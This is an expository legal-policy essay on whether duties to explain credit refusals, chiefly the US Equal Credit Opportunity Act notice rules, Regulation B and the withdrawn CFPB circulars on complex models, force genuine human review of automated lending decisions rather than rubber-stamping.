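# Do Duties to Explain Decisions Force Real Human Review?

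## How a duty to give reasons might make someone review the case

A reason-giving duty is a legal requirement to tell a person the reasons for a decision that affects them. Such duties are common, and many are older than the software that now makes or proposes many decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and in American law a statement of reasons is a standard part of a fair hearing. When software has scored a case, an organisation that must explain a refusal might have to get someone to look at the case first, depending on how it produces the explanation.

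Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan, and the letter lists two reasons: her income is too low for the amount she asked for, and she has made too many recent applications for credit. She could receive the same letter after two very different processes. A loan officer may have opened her file, read the payslips, considered whether a house move explained the applications, decided against her and typed out why. Or software may have scored the file below the lender's cutoff, picked two phrases from a list and put a draft on the officer's screen, and the officer clicked "approve" and went on to the next one.

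The officer who read the payslips gave her meaningful human review, which is examination by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome and uses them. The officer who clicked gave her nominal sign-off, which is approval by a person who does not examine the case and in practice confirms what the software proposed. She cannot tell from the wording of the letter which of these she got. A careful officer may read the whole file and then choose phrases from a menu because it is quick, while a text generator can produce a long, personal-sounding letter about a file that nobody opened. Templated reasons, which are chosen from prepared wording instead of written for the case, are grounds for suspecting nominal sign-off but do not prove it by themselves.

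### Why a regulator would police the letter

A regulator can order officers to review files but cannot easily check how attentively they do it. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose goals differ and cannot tell whether the task was done properly. Duties to explain are one of the basic remedies. They also let the person affected help monitor officials at little expense. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, points out that overseers can require officials to give that person reasons, because he or she has an interest in calling out an error. Rabin, in *Job Security and Due Process*, makes the related argument that courts could protect dismissed public employees' interest in a reasoned explanation through a modest form of review, without the expense of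 a full evidentiary hearing.

Other measures target rubber-stamping more directly. The legal scholar Adam Samaha describes rubber-stamping as following another actor's views "without serious second thought". According to the abstract of his article in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, the most effective measures, such as audits of thoughtfulness and live explanations, tend to cost the most. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods are cheap but do little.

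Courts have their own reasons for relying on the written document. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which Mashaw discusses, the US Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without recording why. The Supreme Court refused to rely on affidavits that officials wrote for the lawsuit, and sent the case back for an inquiry in which the Secretary himself might have to testify. Officials who want to avoid testifying therefore have an incentive to write down their reasons when they make a decision. But once those reasons exist, an earlier decision, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), tells courts not to probe the official's mental processes without some special showing of corruption or bad faith. Having to write reasons encourages officials to think about a case, but the written reasons also protect officials who didn't.

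### The older case for reasons, and Schauer's doubts

Lawyers defended reason-giving long before computers scored loan applications. Mr Justice Sedley, in an English case of the early 1990s quoted in the New Law Journal, said that giving reasons may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions" and show the recipient that the decision-maker has considered them. Strandburg, who writes mainly about how agencies make rules, calls the same effect "show your work" and says that people notice gaps in their reasoning when they set it out, and take more care if they expect outsiders to read it. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe a similar expectation about judges. Researchers have tested this expectation in experiments on people who must justify their decisions.

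Reasons also give the refused person something to appeal against. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court said decision-makers should state their reasons and evidence to show that they had relied only on the legal rules and the hearing. Mashaw reads this requirement as a way to keep the hearing from being a charade. He prefers to argue that authority without reasons treats a person as an object of power, when she can reason for herself and is owed an account. This argument doesn't depend on the practical benefits of giving reasons. If he is right, the applicant whose officer only clicked has lost something even if her letter is entirely true.

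Frederick Schauer (2009) argues in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. An officer who writes "eight months in a job is too short" has in effect announced a rule for every applicant with eight months in a job. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since other people will rely on it and the giver is at least presumptively bound by it next time. That commitment imposes discipline, but it also gives decision-makers a motive to say little, which is grounds for expecting less from a duty to give reasons. He notes that a court may explain little because it knows what a fuller explanation would commit it to, not because it is sloppy or lazy. In lending, his argument helps explain the appeal of stock phrases, apart from how little effort they take. "Income too low for the amount requested", for example, commits the lender to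 almost nothing because it mentions no threshold.

Schauer also doubts that written reasons report how anyone reached a decision. Judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, and he considers it close to conventional wisdom that their opinions make discretionary choices look compelled. Strandburg's answer is that the law demands reasons precisely because human deciders are opaque and prone to bias, and that nobody expected an accurate transcript of their thinking. This answer works where the prospect of scrutiny makes the decider more careful, but it is much less useful where the decider did not produce the reasons.

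### Three links between the letter and the file

A duty to give reasons in a decision letter will lead someone to review the file only if three conditions hold. Someone must form the reasons before the decision is final. The stated reasons must match the real basis of the decision. And someone outside the organisation must be able to test those reasons and impose a penalty if they are false. This section calls these conditions formation, match and test.

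The officer reads the file during **formation**, when she works out her reasons. This can happen after her first hunch. Schauer mentions that judges talk about judgments that "will not write". A judge leans one way, tries to draft the opinion and finds that it cannot be done. An officer who leans towards refusal and then finds no decent reason for it in the payslips may change her mind in the same way. Software that supplies the reasons removes this difficulty, because it can draft a fluent refusal of any application.

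*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes such a plan in Nevada. The state's employment department intended to have a Google AI service analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and recommend a ruling, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and either sign it or, if they disagreed, revise it, in which case the department would look into the discrepancy. Disagreeing would therefore take more work than agreeing. If the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee would also hardly have time to read a transcript.

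Even a reviewer who is willing to question a tool's output may be unable to do so. Strandburg observes that when a tool is inscrutable, people cannot tell whether it failed to consider a relevant fact, so they have no sensible basis for departing from its output. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) therefore recommends giving AI a supporting role and avoiding uses that leave people merely checking outputs.

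Some courts have tried to directly protect the process of forming a decision. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred and a developer wanted to build on, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the representations himself, because a summary gave him only someone else's view of them. Pasquale wants courts to revive doctrines like this one. He says they have no close American counterpart because US law emphasizes explanation. He concedes that it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether a decision-maker considered the losing side's arguments or left a machine to rebut them.

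**Match** depends on whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it corresponds to what actually produced the decision, or merely plausible. Suppose the applicant's score fell mainly because she had opened her bank account four months earlier. "Income too low for the amount requested" would sound sensible, and might accurately describe her finances, but it would be the wrong explanation for the decision.

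How often software gets this right is disputed. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods for explaining machine-learning models often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision. Part of the difficulty is in defining a reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups together explanations that point to the features that "matter" to a decision, including US credit notices, and observes that each type may define "matter" differently. Two methods could therefore give different reasons for the same refusal even if both calculate correctly.

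There is also a gap between the score and the refusal. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who filed a comment on draft Colorado rules in October 2026, distinguishes the inputs that produced a score from the institution's grounds for relying on it. In her summary of the comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, she also asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. These are proposals, but they identify something that even a perfect explanation of a score would omit. The software could name exactly the inputs that lowered the applicant's score even if nobody had asked whether the score was a good enough reason to refuse her.

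**Test** requires, to begin with, that the applicant can do something with what she reads. Thornhill's example is a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". Had the employer said that its records showed four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, the applicant could have disputed the record, the requirement or the inference. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that common explanation methods offer less help than their promoters suggest. Suppose one of these methods indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and it is a sign that the model goes wrong somewhere near her case, but it does not establish that the model was wrong about her. The authors identify three kinds of evidence that would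 give the lender grounds to reverse its decision by its own standards:

- equally well-supported models disagree about her;
- the lender holds false information about her, and correcting it would change the result;
- the lender overlooked a fact that would have overturned the refusal.

A letter with two stock phrases may help her spot false information. It is unlikely to reveal anything about rival models or about facts that nobody looked at.

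Whether a lender reviews files may also depend on the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that properly reviewing a file costs the lender $20, a false reason brings a $5,000 penalty, and one false letter in a thousand is detected. Each false letter then costs the lender $5 on average, which is cheaper than reviewing the file. A larger penalty or more frequent detection would change that calculation, but it would not necessarily lead to review. If the lender can make its reasons true by fixing the software, it will probably do that, and the officer will keep clicking through cases without reviewing them. A penalty for false reasons encourages review only where a person has to read the file to get the reasons right.

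### Informing, exposing and reviewing

People who argue about explanation laws often have different aims in mind. One is to tell the person who was refused where she stands and perhaps what to change. Another is to expose discrimination or error. A third is to force someone to review the case, and a law can serve either of the other aims well without achieving this one.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and wants to know how to qualify next time, while someone contesting it thinks the lender misjudged her. "Pay off your card and reapply" helps the first person but is useless, even slightly insulting, to the second. Software can give that advice without an officer, and may well do so more consistently than a tired officer would.

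A letter giving reasons for a decision is usually not enough to expose discrimination. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that techniques for explaining a model could let a company comply with existing law without helping anyone assess whether the basis of its decisions is defensible. To make that assessment possible, they want explanations of how developers built the model. Even a conscientious officer who reads one file at a time would not supply those explanations.

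Whether forced review is worth having is debatable. In the abstract that Notice & Comment published, Samaha finds the case against rubber-stamping in government "surprisingly limited", since relying on someone else's judgment can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost. That is a fair defence of an organisation that openly decides by score, but not of one that tells applicants a person has considered their case. Samaha also warns that cheap automated reason-writing makes rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop.

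### Five questions to put to each law

Whether a particular duty to give reasons makes the officer review the case depends on who writes the reasons, when they write them, what the reasons are checked against, who checks them, and what happens if they fail the check. The two versions of the car loan refusal differ on these points, although the letters are identical.

| Question | The officer reads and writes | The software drafts and the officer clicks |
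|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reasons? | The officer | The software, from a list of phrases |
| When? | While the officer can still change her mind | Once the score has in practice settled the outcome |
| Checked against what? | The payslips and the credit record | At most, the calculation behind the score |
| By whom? | The officer as she writes, then the applicant or a regulator | The applicant or a regulator, if anyone |
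| With what consequence? | The officer may drop the refusal before it goes out | Depends on the remedy the law provides |

In the second version, much depends on the remedy. If a lender that gives a false reason only has to send a corrected letter, the software can write that too. If the lender must have someone open the file and make a fresh decision, a person does review the case, but only after the applicant has complained.

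## The US credit denial notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. This requirement took effect twelve months later, according to the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021). Lenders meet it by sending an adverse action notice. "Adverse action" is the legal term for refusing credit or worsening its terms.

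Senators set out their aims in a report on the 1976 amendments, which a federal appeals court quoted at length in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (5th Cir. 1983). They thought the law would discourage discrimination "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". They also expected refused applicants to learn where they fell short, and relied on them to correct any wrong information the lender had used. The senators did not list closer reading of files as a benefit. Their first aim comes closest to it, since a lender who expects to explain a refusal may think harder beforehand.

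### Who must send a notice, and when

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. The CFPB defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A car dealer who only passes applications on to lenders must not discriminate but has no duty to send notices. A lender takes adverse action when it refuses to grant credit on substantially the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. Adverse action also includes turning down a request for a higher limit and, with some exceptions, closing one customer's account or worsening its terms.

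The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include the lender's name, a standard paragraph about discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. The lender must also either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days from her request to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally, and a lender that refuses a business with revenue above $1 million owes written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing.

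Regulation B doesn't require anyone to draft reasons before the decision is made, and letting lenders wait for a request weakens the link between giving reasons and forming them. A lender could refuse the car loan applicant today, receive her request on the sixtieth day and send its reasons about three months after the decision. If she doesn't ask, the lender doesn't have to write any.

The regulation does stop lenders from using incompleteness as an easy excuse. A lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacked enough information to decide. If it had enough and turned the applicant down, it must give the real reasons.

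### Reasons that match the decision

The Act requires specific reasons, and under Regulation B these must include the principal reasons, meaning the main factors that actually led to the refusal. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB explains these rules in an official commentary. The introduction to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* says that good-faith compliance with the commentary protects lenders from civil liability. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a score decided the case, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. This includes factors such as "age of automobile",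 the CFPB's example, even though the applicant may not see how the age of her car relates to repaying a loan.

These comments require a faithful explanation, even when another would be more plausible. In the earlier example of the four-month-old bank account, the lender must cite the account and may not cite the applicant's income if income played no part in the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) finds support for the same requirement in the Act's purpose, because a lender free to pick an innocuous reason could hide that it had based the refusal on a protected characteristic.

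The commentary requires less when it comes to quantity and detail. It sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* reports that lenders keep to four in practice, and that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. A lender whose model uses two hundred inputs therefore has considerable freedom in choosing which ones count as principal reasons, and the commentary accepts more than one method of ranking them.

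The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Schauer's point that reasons commit the people who give them hardly applies to such a label, because it contains no rule about how long a residence must be. Labels also make automation easy, because a programmer can attach one to each input in advance and nobody has to write about the applicant's own circumstances.

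The CFPB withdrew two circulars on complex models in 2025 and amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues note that both changes left the notice requirements and the commentary in place. The 2026 amendment nevertheless reduced what an applicant can do with a truthful notice. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking factor could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB's position in *12 CFR Part 1002* is that the Act does not recognise such claims. On that reading, an applicant who learns that the age of her car counted against her has little chance of successfully challenging the use of that factor.

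### How far the comments on human judgment reach

The closest thing to a rule about human review is one sentence in the commentary on judgmental systems, in which a person rather than a score evaluates the applicant. A lender using such a system must give reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An officer who looked only at the payslips could not cite the applicant's recent credit applications, even if they were in the file and would have justified a refusal. An officer who never opened the file could not truthfully give any reason as her own.

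That sentence applies only to lenders that use a judgmental system, and no lender has to use one. Regulation B describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", either alone or together with other information. The commentary also provides for automatic denials based on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and requires only that the lender disclose that fact.

Under the CFPB's comments on record-keeping, a lender that types items from a written application into a computer and decides mechanically from those items alone also need not keep the rest of the application. If the applicant had explained on her form that she made her recent credit applications because she was moving house, and the lender's system had no field for this, her explanation could be lost before anyone thought of reviewing the case.

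A judgmental system is any method of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system. To count as statistically sound, a scoring system must be derived from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validated by accepted methods, and periodically revalidated. A model that nobody has validated is therefore "judgmental" even if it runs without human help. The CFPB explains that the definition sets the conditions for using an applicant's age as a predictive factor, so the distinction has little to do with whether anyone reads the file.

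The sentence about "the person making the decision" does not obviously apply to an unvalidated model. The lender might even argue that it is the "person", since Regulation B defines the word to include corporations. A court could well reject that argument, because reviewing a record sounds like something a human does, but the applicant would still have to argue over the meaning of one word in a commentary.

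If a lender combines a score with human judgment, the CFPB requires the reasons for a denial to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed.

| How the refusal came about | Where the lender must find its reasons |
|---|---|
| Her score fell below the cutoff, and the lender refused her for that | The factors in the score |
| She passed the score, but an officer then refused her | The factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them |
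| Her score fell in a "gray band" between approval and refusal, and an officer then refused her | Both the score and the officer's review |
| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal | That fact |

The commentary does not address an officer who clicks "approve" on a refusal the software proposed. Her case most naturally falls in the first row, since the applicant failed the score and nothing else happened. The letter can then be entirely accurate and lawful, and the officer's failure to open the file breaks no rule about notices. The lender would have a problem only if it presented the click as a judgment, because it would then have to name factors that the officer had reviewed.

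Real human review makes the notice harder to write. After a gray-band refusal, the lender has to draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's review, and it needs some way of knowing what the officer considered. A lender that wants simple notices therefore has a small reason to let the score decide.

### The checklist

Form C-1, one of Regulation B's sample forms, is a notice with blanks for the applicant's details and a checklist of possible reasons. In the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, the list starts with "Credit application incomplete" and "Insufficient number of credit references provided". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* also lists "length of employment", "unable to verify income" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the last of which is almost word for word the reason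 the car loan applicant received.

Lenders have reason to stay close to this list. Proper use of a sample form satisfies the notice rules that the form covers, whereas a lender that writes its own letters risks a court finding them too vague. Ticking a box is also quick, and software can do it.

Under the instructions to the forms, however, a lender should add any of its usual reasons that are missing from the list. The instructions on CustomsMobile give "inadequate down payment" as an example. A lender does not comply by ticking a listed reason it did not use. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, suggests that being able to edit the list may help lenders that judge applicants on unconventional data, such as bank account cash flow.

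Editing the list makes the notices more accurate, but it doesn't involve anyone in individual cases. A compliance officer can add "age of bank account" once, and the software can then tick it for every applicant whose score that factor lowered. These templated reasons would be accurate. In credit law the main objection to templates is that they may be false or vague, and a lender can fix both problems without having anyone read a file.

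### The second notice, about the credit report

A refused applicant often has a right to further information under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law that applies when a lender relies even partly on a report from a credit bureau. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. It must also identify the bureau, state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and tell the applicant that she may obtain a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

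The CFPB warns that disclosing these key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even though they closely resemble principal reasons. The factors explain the applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her for another reason. For instance, high card balances might have lowered her score, while the lender turned her down because of her income. She would then receive two accurate but different lists, one of key factors and one of principal reasons.

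Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, note that the credit-reporting duty covers insurance, jobs and housing as well as lending. They also note that courts seem to examine statements of reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act much more carefully than the source disclosures required by the credit-reporting law.

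The credit-reporting notice encourages the applicant to check her file, where she can find mistakes that no loan officer would recognise. The lender escapes liability for a faulty notice if it can show that it had reasonable procedures for complying, which gives it more reason to invest in systems and staff training than in reading applications. Even if the bureau corrects her report, the notice provision does not oblige the lender to reopen her case.

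### A real review and a failed letter

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner in New Orleans with two sales jobs, applied for $12,000 in credit towards a $15,000 BMW. The dealer phoned his details to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), which obtained a credit report. Robert Bell, a credit supervisor, reviewed the application and the report and decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and too thin, because it showed no sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC's system did not count mortgage payments, so Fischl's $564.80 monthly payment did not help him. Bell's superior approved the decision.

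Fischl then received a form letter that gave the reason "credit references are insufficient". GMAC had marked "disclosure inapplicable" in the section about outside sources. He telephoned, and Bell and his superior gave him more specific reasons. Soon afterwards a local bank lent him the $12,000 at a lower rate than GMAC offered.

The trial court ruled for GMAC, partly because its phrase resembled one on the sample checklist of the time. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It held that the phrase was misleading or at best too vague, and a GMAC employee had admitted at trial that it could cover "many things". Fischl could not tell from the letter how to improve his application, whether GMAC had relied on an error or whether it had discriminated against him. The later phone calls did not make up for the inadequate notice. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, had also recently warned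 lenders against ticking the closest reason on the list. GMAC also lost on the credit-reporting notice because it had relied on the report, even though the report contained nothing bad about him.

Bell reviewed the case himself and formed his own reasons before GMAC refused the loan, but the letter did not satisfy the notice duty because its stock phrase did not convey those reasons. An officer at another lender who clicks through a refusal without opening the file can send a lawful letter, provided the software names the right factors. A real review is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the duty.

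The ruling required little more than a better phrase. Under the current commentary, "length of credit history" would probably have covered part of Bell's reasoning, and it takes no longer to tick.

The case also shows that a clear notice can help an applicant catch errors that a reviewer cannot. The credit report listed one of Fischl's current jobs as a past one, and recorded his Sears account, which was in good standing, only as an inquiry. The second error was directly relevant to GMAC's complaint that he had too little credit history. The opinion does not mention Bell noticing it, and nothing in the report would have alerted him. Fischl would have recognized the error at once, but GMAC's letter did not tell him that it had used a credit report in its decision.

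### What a bad notice costs

An applicant who receives a defective notice can sue within five years. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, she can recover actual damages, which have no cap, and punitive damages of up to $10,000. If she wins, she can also recover costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. In a class action, total punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

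Actual damages can be hard to establish. The Fifth Circuit reminded the trial court that they may include humiliation and harm to a person's credit reputation as well as lost money, but Fischl had ended up with a cheaper loan. An applicant can win punitive damages for a notice violation only if the lender acted maliciously, oppressively or in reckless disregard of the law.

The class cap matters most for software, which repeats the same mistake in every letter. A lender that sent a false reason to 100,000 people would owe the class at most $5 a person in punitive damages, or $1 a person if the lender were worth $10 million. Both are well below the $20 that a proper review of one file cost in the earlier invented example. Individual suits could cost the lender far more, since a hundred successful ones at the maximum would come to $1 million, but each of those applicants would first have to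 suspect that her letter was wrong.

Outsiders have a few ways to find out. The statute leaves applicants free to seek a lender's credit standards through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, but this helps only those who have already sued. Federal agencies also enforce the Act, and the Attorney General can sue a lender over a pattern of violations. In May 2026 the CFPB removed a planned source of evidence by dropping reasons for denial from the data that lenders must collect and report on small-business loans.

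Courts can also order whatever is necessary to enforce the Act's requirements, which cover discrimination and the content of the notice. None of them obliges a lender to have a person examine an application. An applicant who wins only because her notice was vague or false can expect money or a more accurate letter, which the lender can produce without looking at her application again.

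## Federal guidance on complex credit models, and its withdrawal

Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not specifically address a lender that cannot work out why its own model refused someone. The CFPB addressed that situation in two circulars, which it released in May 2022 and September 2023 and withdrew in May 2025. It wrote circulars to help everyone who enforces federal consumer finance law, including state attorneys general and bank regulators, apply it consistently. When it published the 2023 circular in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) explained that circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on lenders.

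### Models that nobody can explain

The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. A lender cannot excuse a bad notice by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque, and its failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense". Rohit Chopra, then the agency's director, said in a CFPB press release (2022) that a company's use of an algorithm it doesn't understand does not reduce an applicant's right to an explanation.

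In an endnote, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method calculates after a model produces its output, only approximate the model. Lenders must therefore be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Many lenders would cite such explanations as evidence that they can explain their models, but a lender could not comply just by buying explanation software and reporting its results.

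The CFPB's reasoning implies that a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it can't extract the reasons for the model's score, although the CFPB did not ban any type of model. A lender owes accurate reasons for every refusal, and if a model's score led to the refusal, the reasons have to come from the score. A lender that can't extract them breaks the law each time it turns someone down. Redrafting the letter won't help, because the lender has no accurate reasons to put in it. In *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), the law firm Cooley warned clients that using such a model may itself violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

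This goes further than the Act's remedies might suggest. A lender could treat capped damages as a cost of doing business, but losing the use of a model affects every application the lender receives.

Adding a loan officer may not solve the lender's problem. If an opaque model scores the car loan applicant poorly and an officer clicks "approve" on the proposed refusal, the score still decided the case and the lender must explain it. If the score instead puts her in the gray band and an officer reads the whole file before turning her down, the lender is no better off, because it must still draw some of its reasons from the score. Even a lender that used the model only to approve people, and sent everyone else to an officer, might have to explain the score, because the applicant reached the officer by scoring too low.

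The lender would be safe if officers decided on refusals without using the score. That would produce real review but give up much of the saving that led the lender to buy the model. Using a model whose reasons the lender can calculate and check is likely to be cheaper. The 2022 circular therefore put much more pressure on lenders' choice of software than on their use of staff.

### Reasons that are too broad

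In its 2023 circular, the CFPB addressed the checklist of reasons on its sample forms. Some lenders treated the checklist as a safe harbour, a practice that the law guarantees to be compliant. The CFPB said the checklist protects a lender only if the ticked reasons are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision. If none of the listed reasons fits, the lender must change the form or tick "other" and write in the right explanation.

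Much of this restated the instructions to the forms, but the CFPB's examples of overly broad reasons were stricter. If an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, the CFPB thought that giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed profession mattered because it affects future earnings. The second phrase is on the CFPB's own checklist.

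Another example was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. "Purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would probably be too vague as a reason. The lender would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods. In a footnote, the CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit limits because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

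The CFPB had a good reason for asking lenders that use unusual data to be more precise. An applicant who reports her income on an application expects the lender to consider it, but she may not know that the lender also has her shopping records. Since the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her, the name of the factor may be her only clue.

### Did the CFPB ask for more than its own form?

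Industry lawyers objected that the 2023 circular required far more detail than the sample form, on which most reasons are a few words long. A lender that ticks "length of employment" doesn't have to say how long the applicant has worked or how long would have been enough. Under the commentary, a lender can also cite "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. It seems odd for the same agency to accept those labels but expect a lender to identify the location of a shop.

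This objection is weak against the profession example. A lender that refuses someone over her profession and writes "income" has named the wrong factor, so the notice is inaccurate rather than too vague. The commentary already required lenders to name the factors they actually scored. The CFPB also pointed to an older example in its form instructions, in which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the checklist's "insufficient credit references".

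The objection has more force against the shopping example, where "purchasing history" is true but broad. If one of the model's inputs was the share of spending at pawn shops, that input is the factor and "purchasing history" is only its category, so a lender can reasonably be expected to name the input. But if the model drew on hundreds of merchant types, each of which moved the score slightly, naming one would be misleading, and the broad label might be the most accurate short answer available. The CFPB left some room for this by writing that a lender would "likely" need more detail, "as appropriate", but a lender choosing wording for thousands of letters would get little practical help from that.

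Even on the strictest reading, a lender could comply without any human review. Software with access to the transaction records can insert "purchases at pawn shops" into a template as easily as "purchasing history". The extra detail would still help the customer, who might notice that the purchases weren't hers.

### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, along with an advisory opinion on notices to existing borrowers and the 2022 document that set up the circular system. The agency gave general reasons for withdrawing them all, including the burden of compliance, and did not identify an error in either circular's reading of the Act.

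Withdrawing the circulars removed no legal requirements, because they had never imposed any. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary still cover most of what the CFPB had told lenders.

| Point in the circulars | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and must match the factors scored | In the Act, Regulation B and the commentary, with no exception for complex models |
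| Ticking the nearest listed reason is not enough | In the instructions to the sample forms |
| The lender must name a factor even if it would surprise the applicant | In the commentary |
| The lender must validate post-hoc explanations | Not stated expressly, but it follows from the duty to be accurate |
| "Purchasing history" is too broad | Not stated expressly, so a court would have to decide how specific is specific enough |

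The implied ban on unexplainable models also remains, because it follows from the duty to give accurate reasons. A lender that cannot explain a refusal is in the same legal position as in 2022.

Lenders do have more room to argue over the last two rows. A lender that relies on an unvalidated approximation can now say that there is no current federal guidance on credit notices against doing so. An applicant's lawyer can repeat the CFPB's old reasoning but will have to admit that the CFPB withdrew it.

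The practical risk for lenders has probably fallen more than the legal risk. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the CFPB had faced a sustained campaign to defund it, fire its staff and halt its supervision of lenders. This is an opponent's description, but a smaller or less active CFPB would make false reasons much harder to detect, because an examiner can ask to see the model, while an applicant can rarely tell whether a plausible reason is false.

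### Notices after the effects test

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B that removed the effects test, also known as disparate impact. Suppose a lender's model gives weight to the age of an applicant's car, and as a result the lender refuses 15 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants. Under the effects test, applicants could use that gap to begin a claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The lender then had to show that using the factor met a business need, and could still lose if a less harmful factor would have worked as well. On the CFPB's current reading of the Act, applicants must show that the lender treated them differently because of their race.

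The change was contentious. Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi (2026), in *The People of America Said No*, used four language models to sort 702 substantive comments on the proposal and found that between 93 and 96 per cent opposed its main changes, which also concerned discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. All three work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. A count of comments also mostly measures who was motivated to write in. Forbes' *New Fair-Lending Rule Leaves AI Mortgage Lenders Exposed This July* (2026) reported that lawyers at one firm saw the rule as a return to the wording of the statute, while the head of a community lending coalition called it "a major step back".

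The notice has become more important as evidence for the claims that remain. Someone who alleges deliberate discrimination has to show why the lender really refused her, and courts often treat a false explanation as a sign that the defendant is hiding something. If her letter blames her income but the model never scored income, she has some evidence. A judge may suspect a motive when an officer gives a false reason, but automation weakens that inference because the lender can blame a badly matched phrase in the software's table.

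However, an accurate notice is now less useful as a lead to a discrimination claim, because an applicant can no longer base one solely on proof that a factor such as the age of her car disadvantages one race more than others.

No letter could have shown the gap in the invented example, because every refused applicant, of either race, may receive the same true reason. The pattern appears only when someone compares refusals across thousands of files. Consumer groups made a similar point about the proposal in Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025). They said that lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so statistics on outcomes may be the only way to detect bias. Applicants now depend more on the notice, but it can't replace the test that the CFPB removed.

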